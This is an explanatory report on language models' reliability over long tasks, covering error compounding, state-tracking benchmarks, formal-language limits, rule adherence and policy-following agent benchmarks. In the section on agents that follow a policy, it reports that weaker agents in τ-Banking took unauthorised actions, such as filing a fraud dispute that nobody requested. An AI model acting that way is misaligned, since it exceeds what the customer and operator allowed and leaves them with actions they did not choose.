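A language model that writes out its work could in principle track the duty roster through a log of any length. In practice, it can make a mistake at any swap, so its reliability over hundreds of swaps depends on how often it gets a single step wrong and whether it recovers afterwards.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then pⁿ. The *horizon* is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s:

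H = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks understate progress. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.95% would barely show in a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% horizon from 693 steps to 1,386. The researchers connect this with a 2025 finding by the evaluation organisation METR that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months.

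For office rules, the last column of the table matters more. At any step accuracy, the horizon at 99% success is only about 1/69 of the horizon at 50%. A model with 99.9% step accuracy would get through a case file of 400 entries without a mistake 67% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, a model could average only about one error per 40,000 steps.

### Measuring step accuracy

Sinha and colleagues measured how well models carry out steps when there is nothing to plan. They gave the models a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

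All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Step accuracy started near 100% and fell over later turns, though a constant accuracy of about 95.5% would produce about the same failure rate by turn 15. The researchers counted an update as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even when that total was wrong, so carrying old mistakes forward does not by itself explain the fall.

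The models remained almost perfectly accurate over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although their accuracy on the first turn was hardly better.

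### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained only correct answers, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect even at turn 100. Errors in the history lowered accuracy for models of every size, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

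The formula's assumption of independent errors is therefore too optimistic for these models. Self-conditioning may also affect agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The researchers read published records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because it is often a matter of opinion whether an earlier mistake caused a later one.

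Deleting old turns from the conversation reduced self-conditioning. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything needed to continue, but it would not work for a rule that refers back to an early entry. Asking the models to recheck their work helped less. Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and Qwen3 hardly improved.

A model can also fail at one part of a task while doing the rest well. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

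The count was right in all 8,000 steps on each of two computers, but the model got worse at recognising duplicates. On one computer, it wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 cases during the first half of the ledger and 39 times in 3,740 during the second half.

The count was still easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on both computers. In another experiment, he raised the count by 10 at one point in the model's history, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Adding a reminder of the true count before each record returned every run to the correct count within two steps.

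Reminding the model of the rules was less successful. In all eight runs where Serval repeated the rules before every record, the model made an error with duplicates within 25 steps. Eight runs of one small model cannot establish a general pattern, but they are a reason to test such reminders before relying on them.

### What reasoning models change

Companies use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out their thinking before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma 3 to think step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

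Written reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could add up a handful of words at most. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, handled more than 100. The last column below shows the estimated longest list at 99% accuracy, calculated with the horizon formula.

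| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Estimate for 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 98 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 19 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 17 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 5 words |

Those estimates are rough because they assume that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take many more trials than the 20 to 50 the researchers could run for each of these models. Even if a model made no mistakes, it would take about 300 trials to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time.

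A sum is also easy because the order of the numbers doesn't matter and a network can add them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models could multiply considerably more with it.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain point. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models failed on large stacks even when the prompt contained the solution method.

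A reply by Alex Lawsen raised two objections to the test. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and a list that long did not fit within the models' output limit. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the Apple researchers still counted the models' answers as failures.

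The output limit cannot explain every failure. Solving the puzzle with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, which fit within the limit, but Shojaee and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100. A small chance of error at each move, compounded over many moves, accounts for that quite well. A model with 99% accuracy per move would make its first error around move 100 on average, and would complete all 1,023 moves correctly about once in 29,000 attempts.

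Sinha and colleagues also interpret the results this way, arguing that the models had a correct plan, since they followed it for many steps, and then failed to carry it out. This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi but less so for the river puzzle, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. Nobody had given it a plan for that puzzle, and errors in execution alone probably don't explain why a model that can make 100 correct moves in one puzzle fails after four in another.

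Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles later in 2025. When they used only river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, so the unsolvable puzzles had made the models look much worse at river crossings than they were. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight discs, which take 255 moves, even when they could work through the solution in smaller portions.

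### Procedures with every step given

Puzzles mix finding a plan with carrying it out. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, removed the planning by stating every step in the prompt. Each of their 55,000 procedures starts with two numbers and applies basic arithmetic to earlier results. Here is a short one, with the results on the right:

```
S1 = 8
S2 = 7
S3 = S1 + S2      15
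S4 = S3 - S2       8
S5 = S4 - S2       1
S6 = S4 - S2       1
S7 = S2 + S5       8
```

Researchers tested 15 open models, ranging in size from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion (Kimi K2.5). On average, the models gave the right answer for 63% of 5-step procedures and 20% of 95-step procedures.

If a constant error rate compounded at each step, accuracy would fall much more steeply. A 63% success rate on five-step procedures implies about 91% accuracy per step, so only about 1 in 6,500 procedures with 95 steps should succeed. The actual fall is probably shallower because the average combines very different cases. Two of the models scored about 2% or less overall, while the best scored 60%. Accuracy was also 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Hard combinations of model and operation fail almost at once, while easy ones still succeed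 at 95 steps, so the average is a poor guide to how long a procedure any particular model can carry out.

Many of the failures were missing answers. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with an answer in the required format fell by 25 percentage points, more than half the drop in accuracy. The models also skipped more steps in longer procedures. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it included instructions both to show all intermediate steps and to output only the final answer.

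Panda and colleagues then checked the intermediate results of the ten models that usually wrote them down. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step one. The first error was most often an arithmetic mistake, but the share that involved using the wrong earlier result, swapping two numbers or skipping a step rose from 22.5% at 5 steps to 36.3% at 95. After giving a wrong final answer, a model almost never corrected it.

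Seven of the ten models reached the right answer despite a wrong step in 12% to 20% of the examples, although some of those steps were only slightly off because of rounding. A company that checks only final decisions would not notice that the model had departed from the procedure.

Repeated multiplication contributed to the difficulty by producing values as high as 10¹⁹⁰. But even when every intermediate value stayed below 100, accuracy fell as procedures got longer, from 59.6% on those with 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% on those with 85 or 95. The largest models did much better on a simpler set of procedures that used small inputs and recent results, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 96.8% and Kimi K2.5 scoring 98.7%. The study did not include commercial models such as Claude, Gemini or the main GPT series.

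### StateBench

Most steps in these arithmetic procedures depend on earlier results, so the tests cannot show whether models struggle with long inputs in general or only with long chains of dependent steps. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, allows that comparison and has tasks at the four levels of finite-state rules: write once, overwriting, wrap-around counters and rearrangement.

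Each task lists updates to between 2 and 16 variables and asks for their final values. The researchers generate a sequence that mixes swaps with ordinary assignments, then replace each swap with a simpler update to make the easier versions. In the overwriting version, for instance, a variable that would have received another's value is assigned that value as a plain number. The four versions thus have the same variables and the same number of updates, which ranges from about ten to 64,000.

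The researchers began by training networks with 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 updates.

| Network | Write once and overwriting | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without positional encoding | Declined as soon as sequences exceeded 256 updates | Did not fully learn the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary encoding | Held up to about 10 times the training length | Did not fully learn the training lengths |
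| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 updates | Perfect at training lengths, then declined at once |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 updates | Held up to about 10 times the training length |

Gated DeltaNet also handled wrap-around counters perfectly at every length, while the transformers failed to generalize across lengths. Hybrids of the two architectures behaved much like Gated DeltaNet.

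The transformers declined on write-once rules even though even a transformer with a fixed number of bits can express every rule at that level. They had evidently learned something that worked at the training lengths but was not the rule. Gated DeltaNet's success also depended on training, since it had scored barely above guessing on a simple write-once task in Pert and colleagues' experiments.

In the next tests, language models trained on ordinary text had to choose the correct final state from five options. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid did well on write-once tasks and got about 90% of overwriting tasks right, but did no better than guessing on rearrangement tasks of any length. Results also depended on the wording. The researchers wrote each task in six ways, including as program code, people moving between rooms and instructions for filling in a spreadsheet. Some small models were almost perfect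 on write-once tasks about "magic numbers" hidden in a text but close to guessing on the same tasks in spreadsheet form.

The last group was four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These had to write out the final values themselves. All four did well on write-once and overwriting tasks. On wrap-around counters and rearrangement, their accuracy fell as sequences got longer and was close to zero once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. In the benchmark's typical format, 10,000 tokens is roughly 400 updates.

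The easier versions are about equally long, so length alone cannot explain these failures. The versions differ in how many updates would change the final result if altered. In a typical write-once or overwriting task, only 8% would, because later assignments erase most earlier ones, compared with about 75% at the other two levels. A model can solve an overwriting task by finding the last assignment to each variable, but in a rearrangement task with 400 updates it has to get about 300 steps right. By the horizon formula, it needs a step accuracy of about 99.8% to succeed half the time.

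The researchers describe the commercial models as reasoning models but do not specify how much reasoning they allowed or whether the models could run code. Writing down the state after each of 400 updates is a very different task from answering after a short deliberation. The models did not solve these tasks under the test conditions, but it is unclear whether they could with room to write out every step.

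### ChomskyBench

StateBench covers only regular languages, while ChomskyBench covers the whole Chomsky hierarchy. Dong and colleagues, who built ChomskyBench, conclude that performance is "strictly stratified" by the hierarchy, but their results do not support the word "strictly". The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by three of the models they tested, and the average over all 12. It separates deterministic context-free tasks, in which the next stack operation is always clear, from nondeterministic ones.

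| Level | GPT-5 | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 25.0 | 33.3 | 5.8 | 22 |
| Deterministic context-free | 6.9 | 20.7 | 18.3 | 13 |
| Nondeterministic context-free | 19.0 | 28.6 | 21.9 | 16 |
| Context-sensitive | 21.4 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Recursively enumerable | 21.7 | 21.7 | 9.5 | 11 |

On average, the models did best on regular tasks and worst on the two highest levels, but the trend is loose. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst on regular tasks, and GPT-5 solved 21.4% of context-sensitive tasks (about six) but only 6.9% of deterministic context-free ones (two of 29). With so few tasks solved, a few lucky or unlucky answers could change the order.

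In a typical task, the model is given a description of an abstract machine and must report several facts about the machine's run, such as the number of steps, the final state and the number of symbols marked. It gets credit only if every answer is right. GPT-5 solved 20% of the tasks in full but got 51% of the individual answers right.

Some tasks may also have ambiguous rules. The example machine that Dong and colleagues print checks palindromes by marking letters at both ends. In one of its states, it has two rules for reading the letter a. One keeps the machine moving right, and the other makes it mark the letter and turn back. The program that checks the answers takes into account where the machine has been, but the rules given to the model don't include that condition. A model could therefore fail this task without misapplying any rule it was given.

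The researchers also had DeepSeek-V3.1 generate 32 solutions to each task. At least one was correct on 39.1% of tasks, compared with 12.5% for a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer solved only 17.4%, so a majority vote often missed a correct answer that the model had found. From the trend as attempts increased, the researchers estimate that solving 90% of tasks would take more than 10,000 attempts per task and a perfect way to recognise the correct one. All 12 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the estimate is for DeepSeek-V3.1, so it may be far off for current models.

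### Three causes of failure

A wrong answer to a long task can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical sign | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The network cannot express the rule at every length | Errors persist on long inputs whatever the training | Written steps or a different architecture |
| The network could express the rule but has not learned it | Good results at familiar lengths and in familiar formats, then a sharp drop | Different training data or a different log format |
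| The network knows the rule but slips in carrying it out | Nearly perfect single steps, with errors accumulating over a long run | Reminders of the current state, checks, or a program that does the steps |

StateBench's transformers illustrate the second cause on write-once rules. On rearrangement, the first cause, limited expressivity, applies to long enough sequences if TC0 and NC1 differ. It probably doesn't explain why these transformers had trouble even at lengths they had trained on, since Liu and colleagues succeeded with 100 updates. Limited expressivity is also unlikely to explain why some models could not multiply two matrices without written reasoning, because multiplying two-by-two matrices takes only eight multiplications and four additions.

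The running totals are the clearest case of slips, since models that made almost no errors on the first turn failed within 15 turns. Dong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ChomskyBench. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to grade the failed answers, and it usually rated the models' understanding of the terminology higher than their application of the rules. This evidence is weaker because DeepSeek-V3.1 had done poorly on the same tasks and some of the answers it graded were its own.

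The commercial models in StateBench do well on short sequences, which suggests that they can swap two values. They may fail on long sequences because they make occasional slips, because they stop tracking every update, or because they reach a limit on output length. To tell which, a researcher would need to see the written steps and locate the first mistake, as Panda and colleagues did with open models.

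### Keeping track of a changing analysis

Knowing which instructions currently apply is often the hard part of office work. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 data-analysis projects based on real notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. A project has about 33 requests, and later ones depend on earlier ones. The user might redefine a measure, try a different cutoff for one question only, or return to the version of a score from before a certain change. The models could write and run code throughout, so they did not have to do the arithmetic themselves.

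Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 48% correct answers, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a project than in the first. Some of that drop probably comes from harder questions, because projects open with simple requests to set up the data, and requests to undo a change can only come later. The models did best on the opening requests, followed by updating a definition, handling temporary changes, and going back to an earlier version, in that order.

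Between 52% and 69% of the failures came from problems that built up over the session, such as using an outdated definition or relying on an earlier wrong result. Taking more steps did not reliably raise scores. Claude 4.6 Sonnet took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower.

Handling a request to return to an earlier version is harder than following the approval rule, where only the latest setting counts. The model has to keep the old versions available and work out which one the user means. Code can store them all exactly, but in these projects the model still had to decide which one to use.

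## Applying policies and many constraints at once

The results of the formal experiments apply only partly to a language model following policies in an office. Most of the networks in those experiments learned one rule from many labelled strings, whereas the language model is given its policy in words, usually several rules at a time, and has to apply them with abilities from earlier training.

### What to expect for the six office rules

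The first two columns of predictions below combine the theory with results from small trained networks. "One pass" means the model answers without notes. The last column gives the nearest results from language models, mostly from StateBench.

| Rule | One pass | With written steps | Nearest result from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund before verification | Should carry over to longer logs | Steps hardly needed | Good results on write-once tasks |
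| Latest approval setting governs | Occasional use of an outdated setting, unless the log records only changes | Should improve if the model notes each change | About 90% for two open models, good results for commercial ones |
| Every third refund audited | Fails on longer logs | Should carry over further if the steps record only changes | Commercial models near zero on long inputs |
| Five staff swap duties | Fails on longer logs | Carries over for some distance with position markers | Open models at guessing level, commercial ones near zero on long inputs |
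| Nested authorisations | Should carry over with one type, less reliable with two | Should improve if the model lists the open authorisations | Averages of 13% and 16% on harder context-free tasks |
| Report repeats a list exactly | Should carry over if no entry repeats | Labels beside the entries should help | No close match |

With two types of authorisation, a counting program can still check a fixed number of levels by keeping a separate count for each type at each level. But the transformers that Butoi and colleagues trained had trouble even with three levels.

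The predictions for office use are extrapolations from small networks and short strings. Those for written steps rest largely on Kraus and colleagues' networks, which tracked odd and even rather than every third item, so the audit prediction is a further extrapolation.

The approval rule has no C-RASP program, yet commercial models did well on the overwriting tasks in StateBench. They were reasoning models, so this doesn't refute a prediction about a single forward pass, but it does make the lack of a C-RASP program a poor guide to how often a reasoning model will apply the wrong setting.

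### Checking that actions respect preconditions

The refund rule restricts the order of actions. AI planning researchers study the problem of checking such an order under the name *plan verification*. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. Under the refund rule, verifying a customer makes "identity verified" true, and paying a refund has that fact as a precondition.

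In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) found that whether a transformer trained only on short plans can verify long ones in one pass depends on how the actions change facts.

| Kind of planning domain | What its actions do | Predicted to carry over? | Office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Only make facts true | Yes | Refunds after verification |
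| Well-formed | Change every fact they list, every time | Yes | Approval settings, logged only when they change |
| Unrestricted STRIPS, the standard formalism | May set a fact to the value it already has | Not always | Approval settings, logged even when nothing changes |
| Conditional effects | Have effects that depend on the current state | Not always | Duty swaps |

The favourable cases need only counting. In one of the test domains, Colors, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove all balls of one colour. The well-formed version forbids adding a colour that is already there or removing one that isn't. The plain version allows both, with no effect:

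```
                                     adds − removes    red in the bag?
well-formed    add   remove   add          1                yes
plain          add   add      remove       1                no
```

In the plain version, the count no longer determines the answer, and the checker has to find the last action that affected red, which is the flip-flop problem. Conditional effects can also require tracking parity. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours, so whether a light is on depends on whether the number of presses that switched it is odd or even.

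Longer plans also tend to involve more objects, just as a longer case file may name more customers. C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, so Sarrof and colleagues added an operation that counts earlier occurrences of the same name, whatever that name is. A program in the extended language, C\*-RASP, can check that each refund follows a verification of the same customer without a built-in list of customers.

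The researchers then trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Half the plans were invalid, and most of those differed from a valid plan by a single action. In Heavy Grippers, a robot carries balls between rooms. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Domain and version | Predicted to carry over? | Longest plans, fixed number of objects | 100 actions, most objects |
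|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, well-formed | Yes | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Colors, plain | No | 63.5 | 66.6 |
| Heavy Grippers, well-formed | Yes | 98.1 | 100 |
| Heavy Grippers, delete-free | Yes | 90.1 | 96.2 |
| Lights Out, well-formed | Yes | Perfect | Not tested |
| Lights Out, conditional effects | No | About 50 | Not tested |

Accuracy on the plain version of Colors was almost perfect for plans of up to 100 actions, so testing only at those lengths would not have revealed a problem. Accuracy on the conditional version of Lights Out never rose above chance, even at the training lengths.

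Rewriting Lights Out made it learnable but required 512 kinds of action instead of one. Each action in the well-formed version specifies which of the affected lights were on before the press, so the log already contains much of what the network would otherwise have to work out. A company could make its roster log well-formed in the same way, by replacing "Ana and Ben swap" with "Ana moves from phones to post, Ben from post to phones". The theorem predicts that a transformer can then learn to check even the roster on longer logs, because whoever writes the entries has already tracked each person's assignment.

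The experiments are weaker evidence about catching forbidden actions. In Colors and Lights Out, every invalid plan was invalid because it missed its goal. Only Heavy Grippers included actions with unmet preconditions, and these always came last in the plan, whereas an improper refund can appear anywhere in a case file. The researchers also used validation plans that included the longer lengths to choose among saved versions of each network.

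Seven of the ten domains in a 2023 planning competition were well-formed, so the favourable class is common, at least among benchmarks. Office logs may be well-formed less often, since a clerk can easily enter a setting that is already in force.

### Many rules at once

Adding rules to a policy need not move it into a harder class of formal language. The set of logs that obey every rule is the intersection of the languages defined by the individual rules. If each rule is regular, so is the intersection, and if each has a C-RASP program, joining the programs with "and" gives a program for the whole policy. However, a language model also has to keep track of all the rules while applying them.

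In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke no rules, with 160 essays per cell.

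| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 and 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

At 80 rules, 4 of the 800 essays were perfect. The format, whether markdown, plain text, prose or a table, made no real difference to this. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

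The fall is larger than a constant error rate would produce by compounding across more rules. Claude Sonnet 5's score at 10 rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays with 40 rules would have been perfect, but only 24% were. Most of the additional rules were also easier ones about single words.

In an earlier study, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), 20 models each wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Newer models did far better in a rerun of the test, described in Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). This is compatible with the zeros in the table, because the table counts only essays that follow every rule. A model that follows each of 160 rules 99% of the time,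 with independent errors, would follow all of them in only 20% of its essays.

Kutomanov (2026) objects in *Instruction Capacity* that such tests don't separate the effect of the number of rules from the difficulty of the task. All the rules apply to the same text, so each new one makes the others harder to satisfy. In one earlier test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters in 97% of cases when that was the only rule, but in 2% when five other style rules also applied.

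To isolate the effect of the number of rules, Kutomanov used rules that don't interact, each requiring the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. A finite transducer with a single state can do this task with any number of rules, so the task is trivial by the standards of the Chomsky hierarchy. The number of rules is therefore a source of difficulty separate from formal complexity.

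Some rules are also harder than others on their own. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o, given one rule at a time, always succeeded at including a title or avoiding commas. It succeeded 73% of the time with a rule about the number of sentences and 62% with one about an exact number of characters. Most of the hardest rules involved counting, which fits the formal account, although character rules are also hard because the model reads tokens rather than individual characters. With ten rules at once, GPT-4o followed each about 85% of the time and satisfied all ten in 21% of its answers, close to the 20% expected if errors were independent.

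### Agents that have to follow a policy

An agent in customer service has to find the relevant rules, question the customer and take actions it may not be able to undo. The benchmark τ-bench, from 2024, tests this with simulated customers and a written company policy. It introduced the measure *pass^k*, the chance that an agent completes a task in all k separate attempts. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and one that has a 50% chance of completing each task both score 50% on one attempt. Over four attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores about 6%.

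*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites early results in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks when given one attempt, but only 25% in all eight of eight attempts. Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the older tasks on the first attempt.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder successor, τ-Banking, with 97 tasks at an imaginary bank that has 698 policy and product documents. A typical task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. A program checks whether the bank's records end up correct. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the policy and the card's history require the agent to cancel it.

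When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of tasks on one attempt. In a later update, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), the best model was GPT-5.5, which solved 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. The update doesn't include the GPT-6 series, and Sierra, which also runs τ-bench, sells customer-service agents. If every task were equally hard, a model that solved 37.4% on one attempt would solve only about 2% on all four. The actual figure is much higher because failures are concentrated in certain tasks, while the model handles others fairly consistently.

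Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The strongest agents in Sierra's update kept searching as the conversation changed and stopped once they had done what the policy required. Weaker agents added steps that nobody had authorised, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card.

On a different benchmark, newer models show the same gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 58.3% of attempts, and its estimated chance of completing a task in all 20 attempts was 46.9%. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its chance of completing a task all 20 times was 17.6%. A company that retried each task until it succeeded would rate Kimi K3 highly but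 learn little about its reliability.

### Rules that contradict expectations

Even a short case file can be unusual. A policy may also reverse what a model has learned to expect, for instance by allowing refunds only for customers who have *not* returned the goods.

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tested this with a penalty shootout in which two sides take five shots each. The model reads a commentary and decides who won. In one version, a side scores by missing the net. In another, a hit earns ice cream instead of a point, which sounds odd but doesn't change the winner. All versions require the same small amount of counting. The table gives average accuracy in percent when the model saw no solved examples.

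| Models | Ordinary rule | Ice cream for hits | Points for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheaper models without reasoning | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Seven more expensive models without reasoning | 93.7 | 95.0 | 84.6 |
| Two reasoning models | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Although strange content didn't lower accuracy, reversing the rule did, and the weakest model, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81% to 48%. Even so, most models mostly followed the reversed rule. A model that ignored it and scored the game the usual way would be right only when the game was tied, about 25% of the time.

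Solved examples in the prompt lowered scores further, but Albright and colleagues took both the examples and the new questions from the harder half of the set, which may explain the drop. Question difficulty can't explain it for the reasoning models, because they had answered all the questions correctly without examples. With examples, their average on the reversed rule fell to 91%.

The mistakes may not come from learned expectations. Models were often less certain when they were wrong, and the researchers accept that some errors could be due to chance. The result supports testing reversed rules, but all 14 models are now old, so it doesn't indicate how current models would do on them.

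### How much memory explains

The agent results suggest that memory is not the main problem. Tasks in τ-Banking take about ten actions, far fewer than the hundreds of updates that separate the levels in StateBench, yet the best model still fails most of them. The difficulty is in interpreting and combining policies. Most of the office rules are also regular, and a typical case file is short enough for a reasoning model to write out every step.

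Ambiguity causes failures that no amount of memory would prevent. *PolicyGuard* (2026) had models repeatedly judge the same contracts against the same company policies, with randomness set as low as possible. For six of the policies, the verdicts were unstable in all five contracts under at least one way of prompting. *PolicyGuard* concludes that repeated failures cluster where the wording of a policy or contract clause is unclear. Every string either belongs to a formal language or doesn't, so formal language theory can't describe a case on which two careful lawyers would disagree.

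The effect of conflicting instructions is less clear. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. Neither adding a second file that forbade such comments nor lengthening the main instruction file from 25 to 500 lines made a detectable difference.

How much the agent had already written did seem to matter, as the odds that it followed the rule fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session. The decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three longer tasks, and McMillan noticed it during the analysis rather than predicting it. Still, this rule requires no memory of earlier functions, so a rule's low place in the hierarchy does not ensure that a model will follow it reliably over a long piece of work.

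Real policies also contain more state than they appear to. "Suspend the account after three late payments in a row" requires a count that resets, and "restore the previous setting when the exception ends" requires remembering the earlier setting. Even a short policy can contain one such clause among twenty easy ones. The formal results are most useful for finding that clause before testing, but they help little in estimating how often a particular model will get it wrong.

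### What a test has to vary

In ordinary records, longer files usually contain more customers, more refunds and more exceptions. If a model is less accurate on longer files, any of these could be the cause, so a useful test changes one at a time.

| Question | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Does length alone cause errors? | The number of irrelevant entries | The relevant events and their order |
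| Does the model keep the count correctly? | The number of refunds | The length of the log |
| Does it find the latest setting? | The distance to that setting, then the number of older ones | The length of the log |
| Can it handle more customers? | The number of customers | The number of actions |
| Does the number of rules matter? | The other rules in the policy | The rule under test and the log |
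| Does it follow the stated rule? | The rule, including its reverse | The log |

Sarrof and colleagues separated plan length from the number of objects in this way. They also paired most valid plans with invalid ones that differed in a single action, so a network couldn't succeed by recognising plans that looked wrong overall. A test for office use should place the changed action at the beginning of some logs, in the middle of others and at the end of others.

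Comparisons across text lengths also need to use the same questions. Eliav ran a second experiment on finding facts in texts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and asked the same 20 questions at every length, along with new ones for each. On the new questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 90% to 100% when one version of the text grew from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. On the repeated questions, it was close to perfect at both lengths, so the apparent improvement came from easier questions.

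The test files should be much longer than the ones developers used while adjusting the prompt. *Beyond pass@1* notes that τ-bench tasks take only minutes and don't vary in duration by design, so even a high score on repeated attempts is weak evidence of how a model would perform over a day's work. A test of the audit rule needs logs with many more refunds than the examples in the prompt.

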